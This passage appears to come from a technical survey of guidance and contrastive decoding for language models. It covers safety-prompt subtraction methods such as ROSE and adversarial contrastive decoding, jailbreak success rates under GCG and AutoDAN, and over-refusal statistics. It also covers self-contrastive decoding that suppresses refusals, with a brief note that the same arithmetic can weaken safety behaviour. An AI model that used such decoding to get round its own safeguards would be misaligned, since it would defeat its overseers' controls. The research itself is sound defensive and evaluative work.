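*Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for this. It compares a model's predictions for the first word with and without a safety prompt. The prompt made refusal words much more likely, while agreement words changed little or became less likely. The analysis covers only the first word, so it doesn't establish how quickly the difference fades.

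The method can backfire if the reversed prompt fails to bring out harmful answers. A model with strong safety training may be more likely to refuse when the prompt openly invites harm. Suppose the opening words "Sorry" and "Sure" have probabilities of 90% and 5% with the safety prompt, but 98% and 1% with the reversed prompt. The odds of "Sorry" over "Sure" are 18 to 1 with the safety prompt alone. Guidance lowers them to about 3 to 1 at γ = 2, and at γ = 3 "Sure" becomes the more likely opening.

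### ROSE and its reversed prompts

ROSE was an early test of this idea on chatbots. Zhong and colleagues used the safety prompt from Llama 2 as the positive prompt for every model and tried three ways of reversing it:

- Rand-Words replaces the text with random words, which turned the assistant into a polka-dotted juggler.
- Opposite-Replace swaps the key words for their opposites, such as "unhelpful" for "helpful".
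- Manual-Reverse is a fluent rewrite that describes a dishonest assistant who can't disobey any command.

They compared these prompts and an empty one on two multiple-choice tests. CValues is a Chinese test of responsible behaviour, and SafetyBench has 11,435 safety questions in Chinese and English. The table shows the accuracy of Alpaca-7B, a model tuned to follow instructions but not trained on human preferences.

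| Subtracted prompt | CValues | SafetyBench, Chinese | SafetyBench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 68.8 | 56.4 | 60.2 |
| Empty prompt | 71.4 | 53.6 | 55.1 |
| Rand-Words | 71.7 | 56.4 | 59.6 |
| Opposite-Replace | 72.1 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| Manual-Reverse | 72.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |

Manual-Reverse did best on all three tests, but on CValues the juggler prompt, which describes nothing harmful, achieved about four fifths of Manual-Reverse's gain. Most of the benefit on that test came from subtracting predictions made without the safety instructions, regardless of what replaced them. Yang and colleagues saw something similar when the meaningless cue "apple" improved a reasoning model. But on SafetyBench, only the two prompts with a reversed meaning helped.

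The exact wording seems to matter less. On Vicuna-7B, subtracting any of eight ChatGPT rewrites of the Manual-Reverse prompt beat ordinary decoding. Zhong and colleagues also found that reversed prompts that lowered the CValues score more when used alone tended to give larger gains when subtracted.

The largest improvements came on tests where the model had to write a reply to a harmful question. The table gives the percentage of replies that ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) classified as harmless or, for XSTest, as refusals.

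| Test | Alpaca-7B, ordinary → ROSE | Alpaca-13B, ordinary → ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 69.0 → 76.5 | 71.5 → 85.0 |
| HarmfulQA | 66.7 → 75.5 | 60.3 → 74.3 |
| XSTest, harmful questions | 76.5 → 88.0 | 74.5 → 85.5 |

On SafetyBench, the average gain across ten models was only about 1 point. One reason may be that picking the safe option from a list mainly requires identifying it, while a written reply also depends on whether the model begins to comply, which a system prompt can influence more easily.

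On DangerousQA, the safety prompt raised Alpaca-7B's score far more than ROSE's subtraction did. The model scored 25% without a system prompt and 69% with the safety prompt, and ROSE added another 7.5 points.

Zhong and colleagues varied the strength α, the weight on the subtracted logits, from −0.5 to 1.1 and measured Alpaca-7B's accuracy on CValues. Accuracy rose steadily up to α = 0.7, which is equivalent to γ = 3.3 with a raised temperature, but was lower at α = 1.1. For written replies they chose α = 0.5, equivalent to γ = 2. Accuracy was low at negative values of α, as expected, because these values add the reversed prompt's logits instead of subtracting them.

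#### How far to trust the results

ChatGPT is an old, cheap model and a weak judge of safety, but a limited check supported its verdicts. GPT-4 gave similar overall verdicts on the two Alpaca models' answers to DangerousQA, and human raters roughly agreed with both judges on the smaller model's answers. The other tests had no such check.

A bigger concern is that, on DangerousQA and HarmfulQA, the judge only had to decide whether a reply was harmful, so an evasive or meaningless reply would pass. ROSE did raise the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, from 37.3% to 43.2% for Alpaca-7B and from 48.2% to 52.8% for Vicuna-7B. This suggests that the text remained usable at the chosen strength. However, Zhong and colleagues do not report how often the models refused harmless questions, although XSTest contains 250 of them for measuring this.

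The models are also old, and some had little safety training. On CValues, ROSE raised Alpaca-7B's score by 3.7 points, but InternLM-chat-7B's by only 0.6 and Qwen-chat-7B's by 0.1. The latter two had been trained on preferences. Llama 2's chat model had too, yet it still gained 3.7 points, so safety training doesn't always remove the benefit.

### Optimizing both prompts

Hand-written prompts may not produce the strongest contrast, so *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) optimizes both prompts automatically. It uses soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that go directly into the model in place of words, so an algorithm can adjust them gradually without changing the model.

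To get training data, they asked ChatGPT for 100 harmless and 100 harmful instructions and collected three replies to each. They adjusted the safety prompt to make refusals of harmful instructions more likely and compliance less likely, and adjusted the opposing prompt to do the reverse. Both prompts also had to preserve normal answers to harmless instructions, which should limit over-refusal. The whole process took less than three minutes per model.

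The researchers then used the same subtraction as ROSE, with α = 0.5. The table gives the average percentage of replies that ChatGPT judged harmless on five tests, each with 100 harmful requests. The middle two columns show results for a hand-written safety prompt when the predictions made with no prompt or with a hand-written opposite prompt are subtracted.

| Model | Safety prompt only | Subtract no prompt | Subtract hand-written opposite | Optimized pair |
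|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom 7B | 41.6 | 60.2 | 56.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama 2 uncensored 7B | 50.4 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3 uncensored 8B | 72.0 | 91.2 | 85.6 | 98.6 |
| Guanaco 7B | 72.6 | 81.4 | 83.0 | 92.2 |
| Guanaco 13B | 78.6 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.2 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.4 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 97.2 |

Optimization added an average of 8 points over the hand-written opposite, but nearly all of the gain came from models with weak safety behaviour. It added nothing on Vicuna 13B and about 1 point on Mistral 7B, whose scores were already close to the maximum. Leaving the negative prompt empty worked about as well as using a hand-written opposite, which again suggests that the negative prompt doesn't always need harmful content.

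Replacing the prompts one at a time gives a better idea of where the improvement came from. These figures are averages over three of the tests.

| Prompts | Llama 2 uncensored | Llama 3 uncensored |
|---|---|---|
| Both hand-written | 82.3 | 86.0 |
| Optimized negative prompt only | 83.7 | 90.3 |
| Optimized safety prompt only | 88.0 | 97.7 |
| Both optimized | 94.7 | 99.3 |

On both models, a better safety prompt helped more than a better negative one. Zhao and colleagues found that the optimized safety prompt also beat the hand-written one without any subtraction, so part of the gain would be available with the usual one run per token. Subtraction could strengthen a safety prompt on these models but not replace it. When they removed the safety prompt and still subtracted the optimized negative prompt, only 17% of replies were harmless on either model.

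The optimized pair also made Mistral 7B more resistant to two jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Under one of them, the share of harmless replies rose from 21% to 75%. Usefulness changed little on two uncensored models, but Guanaco 7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 92% to 85%. The test used only 100 instructions, so that drop could be due to chance.

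### Refusing harmless questions

A model that refuses every request would score perfectly on most of these tests, but it would also refuse harmless requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. Guidance towards a restrictive prompt can worsen this over-refusal, as Dong and colleagues found when models told to serve one field started refusing relevant questions.

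Shi and colleagues traced part of the problem to individual words. They asked models to classify questions as safe or unsafe and estimated how strongly a word such as "kill" influenced the decision. The word had a similar influence whether the sentence was about a person or a computer program, and a safety prompt increased that influence. Amplifying a safety prompt would therefore probably amplify this mistake as well.

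Self-contrastive decoding reverses the direction of the subtraction. It runs the model with and without the safety prompt, then subtracts the prompt's effect. In guidance terms, the run without the safety prompt takes the place of the prompted distribution, and the run with it is the one subtracted. Setting γ = 0 gives the model with its safety prompt, γ = 1 gives the model without it, and higher values push further away from refusal. The method's own strength parameter, α, equals γ.

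The table shows how often four models refused the harmless questions in XSTest, as judged by GPT-4.

| Model | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 2.5 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.4% | 38.8% | 38.0% | 27.6% | 19.2% | 10.0% | 17.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 42.4% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 28.6% | 22.4% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 18.8% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 5.2% | 2.0% | 6.4% |
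| Vicuna 13B | 14.0% | 5.6% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

All four models refused least at γ = 2.5, which Shi and colleagues then used for eight models. The average refusal rate on XSTest was 37% with the safety prompt, 21% without it and 5% with the subtraction, so deleting the prompt accounted for half of the improvement. They had also used XSTest to choose γ, so this result may somewhat overstate the benefit. On OKTest, a set of 300 harmless questions that they built, the rates were 28%, 14% and 7%.

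The method reportedly has almost no effect on safety, but the evidence is thin. In a comparison of four models' replies to harmful questions with the original replies, neither set won clearly more often. The comparison doesn't give the share of harmful requests that each model answered, which an operator would need to know before using the method. The same arithmetic can also weaken a model's safety behaviour when someone else controls decoding.

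### An independent test of ROSE

*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ROSE on four chat models alongside other training-free methods. It also tested the Llama 2 safety prompt by itself, which is the fairest baseline because ROSE uses the same prompt and adds the subtraction.

Each cell below gives the results for no safety prompt, the safety prompt alone and ROSE, in that order. Higher is better in every row. Another language model scores chat quality out of 10, and the other figures are percentages.

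| Measure | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 67.5 / 90.0 / 82.5 | 98.5 / 100 / 99.0 | 90.5 / 97.5 / 83.0 | 88.0 / 97.5 / 70.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 55.6 / 52.1 / 52.4 | 23.7 / 22.0 / 22.3 | 45.4 / 28.4 / 28.5 | 63.8 / 55.7 / 48.8 |
| Chat quality (MT-Bench) | 8.18 / 7.84 / 7.16 | 6.96 / 5.88 / 6.68 | 7.50 / 7.85 / 7.81 | 8.95 / 8.94 / 8.29 |
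| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 48.7 / 50.4 / 56.1 | 31.5 / 32.3 / 34.8 | 30.7 / 36.1 / 44.8 | 41.1 / 43.3 / 53.1 |
| Avoiding stereotypes (BBQ) | 86.7 / 76.8 / 67.7 | 46.1 / 42.1 / 42.2 | 83.7 / 73.9 / 68.6 | 94.8 / 92.4 / 86.7 |

On all four models, the safety prompt alone led to more refusals of harmful requests than ROSE did. On both Llama 3.1 models, ROSE did worse than having no safety prompt. The paper's summary describes methods of this type as offering modest but consistent safety gains, which doesn't match its results for ROSE.

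Si and colleagues suspect that unsafe replies are particularly hard to elicit from Llama 3.1. That would explain why ROSE failed to help, but not why scores fell. The reversed prompt may have made these models refuse more readily than the safety prompt did, as in the 98% example. Subtracting it would then have penalised refusals. Nobody seems to have checked this directly.

Measurement error may also account for some of the fall. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so a harmless reply without such a phrase would count as a failure to refuse. Still, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 27.5 points lower than with the safety prompt alone, and such replies would have to be very common to explain the whole drop.

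The safety prompt caused most of the MMLU loss for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but on the larger model the subtraction lowered the score by another 7 points. Llama 2's MMLU scores mean little because they were close to chance throughout. Chat quality fell on Mistral and the largest model, but on Llama 2 the subtraction recovered some of the quality lost to the safety prompt.

TruthfulQA scores improved on every model, probably because the reversed prompt also tells the model to give false information, so subtracting it favours true answers. This suggests that the subtraction worked as intended when the reversed prompt elicited the unwanted behaviour. Scores for avoiding stereotypes were lower on every model than with no prompt, and Si and colleagues suspect that biased answers are harder to elicit.

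#### Jailbreaks, over-refusal and watermarks

ROSE looked better against jailbreaks. The researchers tested the three smaller models with two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Llama 2 already resisted AutoDAN almost completely, and ROSE helped it only slightly against GCG. The table shows the attacks' success rates on the other two models.

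| Model and attack | No safety prompt | Safety prompt alone | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GCG | 78.0% | 10.0% | 18.0% |
| Mistral 7B, AutoDAN | 76.0% | 61.0% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GCG | 58.0% | 5.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN | 71.0% | 52.5% | 21.5% |

The subtraction cut AutoDAN's success rate to less than half of what it was with the safety prompt alone, but it weakened the defence against GCG. An operator would therefore need to know which attacks to expect before choosing ROSE over a plain safety prompt.

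ROSE also avoided much of the over-refusal that the safety prompt caused. On Mistral, the refusal rate for harmless XSTest questions was 9% with no safety prompt, 23% with the prompt and 12% with ROSE. The model also refused fewer harmful requests with ROSE than with the prompt, so ROSE may have made it refuse less often overall without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

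ROSE unexpectedly made watermarked text easier to identify. Watermarking slightly favours a secret subset of tokens during generation, and on Llama 3.1 8B, ROSE raised the share of favoured tokens from 36% to 80%. ROSE raises the temperature as well as applying guidance, and the watermark's small bonus probably has more effect in the flatter distribution.

### Subtracting only when a reply looks unsafe

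All the methods so far apply the subtraction to every token of every reply. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, measured the drawbacks of this on Qwen2.5-7B, released in 2024. They subtracted the predictions of a separate, uncensored version of the model given an unsafe prompt, so the test combines ROSE's reversed prompt with DExperts' anti-expert.

As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful replies fell from 12.3% to 6.6%, but the quality score for replies that had needed no correction fell from 64.5 to almost zero. This collapse is expected, because at α = 1 the formula uses only the likelihood ratio. The collapse also confirms that a harm score alone can be misleading, since useless text rarely contains usable harmful instructions.

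CARE applies the correction only when a guard model, a separate safety classifier, flags the text. It holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user. If the guard flags a problem, CARE deletes those tokens and generates them again with the subtraction switched on, up to five times. With α still at 1, harmful replies fell to 4.6%, and quality was 49.6 instead of almost zero.

Hu and colleagues also tested a correction without subtraction. After deleting the flagged tokens, the software prompts the model to criticise its own reply and inserts the criticism before the model continues. With this method, 4.5% of replies were harmful, practically the same as with subtraction, and quality was higher at 56.0. When a guard model triggered the correction, subtracting an unsafe prompt had no clear advantage over self-criticism.

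## How text degrades and diversity falls at high strength

Hu and colleagues saw quality collapse when they scored tokens by the likelihood ratio alone, but it can start to decline at much lower strengths. Guidance can promote words that make no sense in context, narrow the output to a few continuations typical of the prompt, or lead the model into text so unusual that its later predictions get worse. These failures need different tests, since a fluency check would detect an out-of-place word but not a hundred near-identical answers.

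### Words that don't belong

A nonsense word can win the way token D did in the four-token example, through a high ratio between two tiny probabilities. Such ratios are unreliable partly because training rarely corrects them. A word with a true probability of one in a million appears only about once in a million such positions.

In *CorrSynth*, Kowshik, Divekar and Malik (2024) use a related contrast to generate training data and note that it sometimes raises the probability of irrelevant tokens. They apply a plausibility threshold, as do Mu and colleagues, who acknowledge that the threshold does not fit the formula's probabilistic interpretation but report that it works well in practice.

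In a test by Sanchez and colleagues, output improved and then got worse as γ rose. They asked GPT-J, an open model not built specifically for programming, to write code in C, Java or Python, and took 25 samples for each language. At γ = 1, 14 of the 75 outputs were not code. The number fell to 7 at γ = 1.25, then rose to 11 at γ = 1.5 and 15 at γ = 1.75. These counts are small, and we can't tell from them whether stray words caused the failures.

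Image models often work best at strengths of 3 to 5, while most of the text prompts that Sanchez and colleagues tried worked best below 2. They suggest several reasons but didn't test them. Logits cover a much wider range than pixel values, and changing the largest logit alters the probability of every other token. The predictions with and without the prompt may also differ more in text than in image generation, where they become nearly the same after a few steps and leave guidance little to amplify. Another likely reason is that an image model can still adjust the whole picture at later steps, while a left-to-right language model can't revise earlier words.

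### A narrower range of continuations

Guidance can make the output too predictable even if every word is plausible. Falcon-7B's mean entropy fell from 5.4 to 4.7 at γ = 1.5, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Entropy can be converted into the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. Sanchez and colleagues don't state their unit. If it is bits, the number of tokens fell from 42 to 26, a drop of 38%. If they used natural logarithms, as most software does, it fell from about 221 to 110, a drop of 50%.

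Guidance also changed which tokens were likely. Sanchez and colleagues compared the tokens that made up the top 90% of the probability with and without guidance, and the two sets shared only about half their tokens.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring More to Solve More*, derive a condition for when guidance lowers entropy. They start from the unprompted distribution, but the same derivation works from the prompted one, which is the relevant case when γ rises above 1:

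change in entropy per unit of γ, at γ = 1 = −Cov[log p(x|c), log(p(x|c) / p(x))]

Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, that is, when likely tokens tend to have higher ratios. In the four-token example, the covariance is negative, so entropy rises at first.

Guidance can narrow the output even among continuations that fit the prompt equally well. Suppose a prompt asks for a story set in Paris, and the next word is the location of the opening scene. With the prompt, the probabilities are 30% for "tower", 30% for "café" and 40% for "kitchen". Without it, they are 0.3%, 1% and 40%, and the rest goes to words that the prompt rules out. The prompt therefore multiplies the probabilities of the three words by 100, 30 and 1. At γ = 2, "tower" gets 76%, "café" 23% and "kitchen" 1%. A story set in Paris can begin in a kitchen, but guidance favours words that the prompt makes more likely, and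 "kitchen" is just as likely without the prompt.

Sanchez and colleagues print two stories by GPT-2 medium that begin "The dragon flew over Paris, France". At γ = 1, the story soon drifts to Nazi puppets and an "emperor of the United States", and it mentions the dragon only twice, including in the opening. At γ = 1.5, the word "dragon" appears 14 times, and the phrase "the dragon was born" appears four times in a few sentences. The researchers prefer the guided story, which stays on topic but is very repetitive. This is only one pair of stories, from a small, old model that was prone to repetition even without guidance.

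### Errors that build up

Models learn mostly from text people wrote, so they have little training in continuing from a word no writer would have chosen. After guidance inserts such a word, the predictions with and without the prompt may both be poor. The difference between them then contains more error and less information about the prompt, but guidance still amplifies it, which could make another odd word more likely.

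Nobody seems to have measured this process in guided text. The closest evidence comes from studies of repetition loops, in which a model keeps repeating a short phrase. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) studies these loops in language models without guidance, including some made smaller by pruning. It finds that a loop often depends on a few tokens near its start, and that replacing a couple of them with other likely tokens can prevent the loop. A single bad token caused by guidance might therefore be enough to start a loop. *LZ Penalty* (2025) describes loops as uncommon in leading services but documents one from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also without guidance.

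However, guidance could also reduce repetition. *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation* (2026) tests models that produce an image token by token. It fills the first 20% of each image with one common token and lets the model continue. The predictions with and without the prompt both tend to repeat that token. If a language model does the same, but more strongly without the prompt, the repeated word has a ratio below 1 and guidance would help break the loop. Guidance would make the repetition worse if the prompt itself encourages the repeated word, as it probably did with "dragon".

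Step-by-step reasoning is especially vulnerable because each step depends on the previous ones. Sanchez and colleagues tested two chatbots, WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B, on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The prompt contained worked examples, and the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Low strengths raised accuracy and reduced the number of answers the scoring program couldn't read. Above γ = 1.5, accuracy fell, but the share of unreadable answers stayed small. The same happened on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

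The format may have survived because the worked examples demonstrate it. They make a closing phrase such as "The answer is" much more likely, and guidance strengthens that effect. The right number often depends on the reasoning so far, which is also in the subtracted run's context. After "192/8 =", both runs may predict "24", so the ratio of its probabilities in the two runs would be near 1, while a wrong number that appears only in the question could have a high ratio. This explanation is untested. An operator who checks only whether answers are well formed would miss the drop in accuracy.

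### Many attempts at the same problem

Sampling many answers to one problem gives some information about diversity. Sanchez and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks. Each prompt contains the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model's code is run against tests. The score pass@k is the share of tasks for which at least one of k samples passes the tests. Pass@1 measures how often a single attempt works, while pass@100 also counts tasks the model solves only rarely.

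Guidance can raise the success rate of single attempts while making a large set of attempts less useful. Suppose there are two tasks, and guidance raises the success rate on the easy one from 50% to 60% but lowers it on the hard one from 2% to 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 30%. Without guidance, 100 attempts at the hard task have an 87% chance of including a correct one, so average pass@100 is about 93%. With guidance, the hard task is never solved, and average pass@100 falls to 50%.

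The table gives results for CodeGen-350M, a small programming model, at three temperatures.

| γ | Pass@1, temp. 0.2 | Pass@100, temp. 0.2 | Pass@1, temp. 0.6 | Pass@100, temp. 0.6 | Pass@1, temp. 0.8 | Pass@100, temp. 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0% | 22.0% | 8.9% | 23.7% | 7.2% | 29.4% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% | 10.0% | 25.5% | 7.8% | 22.5% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 18.9% | 9.7% | 23.7% | 8.3% | 24.9% |
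| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% | 9.9% | 24.9% | 8.0% | 26.1% |
| 1.75 | 10.3% | 18.2% | 9.2% | 23.7% | 7.7% | 24.2% |
| 2.0 | 8.6% | 17.6% | 7.6% | 20.1% | 7.4% | 21.3% |

At a temperature of 0.2, γ = 1.1 and γ = 1.25 raise pass@1 and lower pass@100, as in the two-task example. Sanchez and colleagues also found many tasks that the model occasionally solved without guidance but never with it. They conclude that guidance makes the model follow the prompt more closely but slightly reduces variability and creativity. At γ = 2, both scores are lower than without guidance, so the code itself has become worse, not just less diverse.

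The evidence is weaker than the first two columns suggest. The drop in pass@100 from 22.0% to 20.1% amounts to about three tasks. At a temperature of 0.6, pass@100 doesn't fall clearly until γ = 2. At 0.8, every guided score is below the unguided one, but the scores fall, rise and fall again, which looks like noise. Pass@100 is also an indirect measure of diversity, because it would fall even if the model wrote a hundred different programs for a hard task and all of them were wrong.

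Results from the larger CodeGen models, with 2 billion and 6 billion parameters, can't be used to settle the question. The 2023 paper prints identical figures for both models at every temperature, guidance strength and value of k, so at least one set must be a copying error. The peer-reviewed version repeats the same figures.

When Sanchez and colleagues had the same small model write a single function that should return a picture of a red square, γ = 2 raised the number of programs returning the right type of data from 289 to 546 out of 1,600. As in the arithmetic tests, strong guidance helped the model meet a requirement stated in the prompt, but the same strength lowered accuracy on a wider range of tasks.

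### Direct measures of diversity

A more direct test compares the samples with each other. Distinct-2 is the number of different word pairs in a set of texts divided by the total number of pairs, so repetition lowers it. Self-BLEU measures how many short phrases each sample shares with the others, and a higher score means less variety. Published measurements of this kind seem scarce for guided text, particularly from ordinary left-to-right models, and the clearest come from diffusion models.

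Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a small model to paraphrase questions. The model works on numerical representations of words and converts them back into words. He generated five paraphrases of each question and measured how similar they were with self-BLEU. As the guidance strength γ rose above 1, the paraphrases became more alike. Their quality improved and then declined, peaking at about γ = 2.5 when the strength was constant.

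Buzzard also found that guidance can amplify errors late in generation. By then, the predictions with and without the prompt often settle near the same word, so the small difference that guidance enlarges is mostly error. At γ = 2.5, the model's final predictions were further from any real word than they were without guidance.

Zhang and colleagues tested LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion language model, on two sets of programming tasks. They tuned the guidance strength and generated up to 32 samples per task.

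| Test | No guidance | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 32.9% | 33.7% |
| HumanEval, pass@32 | 41.1% | 41.2% |
| MBPP, pass@1 | 40.2% | 37.3% |
| MBPP, pass@32 | 48.2% | 45.9% |

Neither test shows the pattern seen with CodeGen, where guidance improved single attempts but worsened the set of attempts as a whole. Guidance made almost no difference on HumanEval and lowered both scores on MBPP. Tuning may have kept γ out of the range where diversity falls most.

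The HumanEval samples could have been more diverse. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which rewards variety in meaning within a text, raised pass@32 from 41.1% to 55.8% at a temperature of 0.2. Ordinary sampling did about as well at a temperature of 0.7, so raising the temperature recovered solutions that guidance had not.

They also plotted distinct-2 against perplexity for stories and lists of ideas, and describe guidance as overly conservative on the lists. But perplexity can be a misleading measure of quality, because repetitive text is easy to predict. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that, in models that reuse their own earlier estimates as input, perplexity improves as the text becomes more repetitive. Repetition could also improve the perplexity of guided text.

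*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) measures output variety under a different kind of steering, which changes the model's internal signals. Using four sets of 1,000 outputs, it finds only a small loss of variety, with self-BLEU rising from 0.130 to between 0.134 and 0.144. A similar test of guidance is missing but would not be hard to run, and if it covered a current chat model at several values of γ, with human ratings of quality, it would show much more about guidance than pass@100 can.

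### When less variety is a problem

Guidance is meant to remove some variety, since an operator who asks for sad replies wants fewer cheerful ones. The loss becomes a problem when guidance also removes replies that would have satisfied the prompt, and how much that matters depends on the task.

When a question has one correct answer, narrowing the output distribution helps if probability moves to that answer. Variety matters more if the software takes a majority vote over several sampled solutions, because voting works best when the mistakes differ. If guidance leads every sample to the same mistake, the majority vote will select it. Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of this on GSM8K, where guidance raised accuracy from 71.5% to 73.2% with five solutions per problem.

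Variety is much more valuable when a program can check the answers, because one correct sample is then enough. In the CodeGen results, the best setting for a single attempt was γ = 1.1 at a temperature of 0.2. With 100 attempts, the best setting was no guidance at a temperature of 0.8, which solved 29.4% of the tasks, compared with 20.1% for the setting that was best for a single attempt.

Kowshik and colleagues point out that a story can have a complex plot and many characters yet overlap heavily with other stories by the same model. Someone who reads only one guided story may be glad that it stays on topic, but a writer who asks for ten plots, or a developer who needs thousands of examples to train another model, is more likely to notice if the same places, characters and ideas keep coming back.

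## Choosing the strength and the tokens to guide

Published tests have found the best guidance strength to be anywhere from 0 to more than 3. The table combines results from earlier sections with two studies of context-aware decoding, the form of guidance that strengthens the influence of a supplied document. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary documents and documents altered to contradict what the model had learned. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also measured how often a model keeps its own correct answer when the document is false.

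| Study | Task | Model | Best γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez and colleagues | Following a system prompt, judged by volunteers | GPT4All | 3 |
| Sanchez and colleagues | Writing code, one attempt per task | CodeGen-350M | 1.1 |
| Sanchez and colleagues | Writing code, 100 attempts per task | CodeGen-350M | 1 |
| Mu and colleagues | Keeping to a system prompt despite distracting examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 |
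| Mu and colleagues | Guarding an access code | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 (highest tested) |
| Dong and colleagues | Meeting precise requirements | Five chat models | 2 |
| Dong and colleagues | Adopting a described personality or opinions | The same five models | 3 (highest tested) |
| Zhong and colleagues | Choosing responsible answers | Alpaca-7B | 3.3, at a raised temperature |
| Yang and colleagues | Science, mathematics and code, guiding only uncertain tokens | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 1.5 |
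| Wang and colleagues | Answering from an altered document | Llama 3 8B | 2 (compared only with 1) |
| Wang and colleagues | Answering from an ordinary document | Llama 3 8B | 1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Answering correctly despite a false document | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 |

Some of these peaks are shallow. On the distractor tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 75.6% and 78.8% at every strength from 1.3 to 2, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Dong and colleagues tried only strengths of 1, 2 and 3, so the best value for precise requirements could be 1.5 or 2.5.

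A tuned strength can also be worse than no guidance. Wang and colleagues chose γ for each of five ordinary question sets using 500 validation questions per set, settling on 1.25 for three sets and 1.5 for two. Guided decoding at these strengths averaged 59.2% on the test questions. Ordinary decoding averaged 62.9% and scored higher on all five sets.

### Why no value transfers

The same γ has a large effect when the predictions with and without the prompt are far apart, and a small effect when they are close. For strengths near 1, the guidance formula gives a simple approximation of how far the model moves from its ordinary predictions:

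KL(guided‖prompted) ≈ ½ · (γ−1)² · variance of the log likelihood ratio

The variance is over tokens drawn from the prompted distribution, and the logarithms are natural. For the amount of change to stay the same, γ−1 has to be inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the log ratio. Suppose removing a whole prompt gives a standard deviation of 1, while changing one word of it gives 0.2. By this approximation, γ = 1.5 in the first case produces about as much change as γ = 3.5 in the second.

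The right amount of change also differs from one question to the next. Jiang and colleagues derive the strength at which two tokens, a and b, become equally likely:

γ at the tie = log(odds of b over a without the prompt) / log(likelihood ratio of a / likelihood ratio of b)

D and A in the four-token example tie at a strength of log 6,000 / log 120, or about 1.82. If the model has learned a wrong answer and a document corrects it well enough to put the right answer on top, the tie lies between 0 and 1, so ordinary sampling is enough. If a false document overrides a right answer, the tie also lies between 0 and 1, but only a strength below it brings the right answer back. A strength above 1 is useful when the prompt raises the right answer's odds against a wrong one but still leaves it less likely. The best γ for a set of questions depends on how many of each kind it contains.

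Jiang and colleagues found that models' answers changed sharply between γ = 0 and γ = 1. With false documents, Llama 3 8B answered 92% of questions correctly at γ = 0, 18% at γ = 0.75 and 4.5% at γ = 1. Given a document that named Lyon as the capital of France, all four base models they tested answered "Paris" at γ = 0 and "Lyon" at γ = 1.

Guidance strengths above 1 reduced accuracy even when the document was correct and the model already knew the answer. Raising γ from 0.75 to 2 cut accuracy on these questions from 82% to 21% for Llama 3 8B, from 87% to 36% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 81% to 25% for Mistral 7B. This happened partly because guidance also changes the probability of the token that ends the reply. Llama kept writing after the answer, while Qwen stopped too early and gave "Greenland" for "Greenland shark". Mistral produced rows of underscores and scraps of website text. The test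 required an exact match, so a full sentence containing the right answer counted as wrong, and the figures for Llama probably overstate the harm.

### Removing implausible tokens

The plausibility threshold, borrowed from contrastive decoding, removes every token whose probability given the prompt is below a fixed fraction, often 0.1, of the most likely token's probability. Guidance then applies only to the remaining tokens.

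In the four-token example, A has the highest prompted probability, 50%, so the cut-off is 5%. D has only 1%, so it is excluded. At γ = 3, D would otherwise take 98% of the probability. Without it, A gets 17%, B gets 16% and C gets 67%, so the most likely token is now one that was reasonably likely before guidance.

The threshold doesn't limit how strongly guidance favours one surviving token over another. At γ = 5, for example, C would have a probability of 96%. The threshold can also remove a token the operator wants. If "The" has a probability of 60% as the first word of a reply and "Oh" has 4%, a cut-off of 6% removes "Oh" whatever the guidance strength.

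With a fraction of 0.1, guidance has no effect once the top token has more than about 91% of the probability, because no other token can reach the threshold. The threshold is much looser when the model is unsure. If the top token has only 2%, every token with at least 0.2% remains, and there could be hundreds of them.

Mu and colleagues took their threshold of 0.1 from the original work on contrastive decoding. They also tried other values and found that the threshold gave modest gains. They compared these on their further-trained model, using the rule-following test on which guidance barely changed the scores. A threshold could matter more for a model that guidance affects strongly, particularly at high γ.

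### Guiding only uncertain tokens

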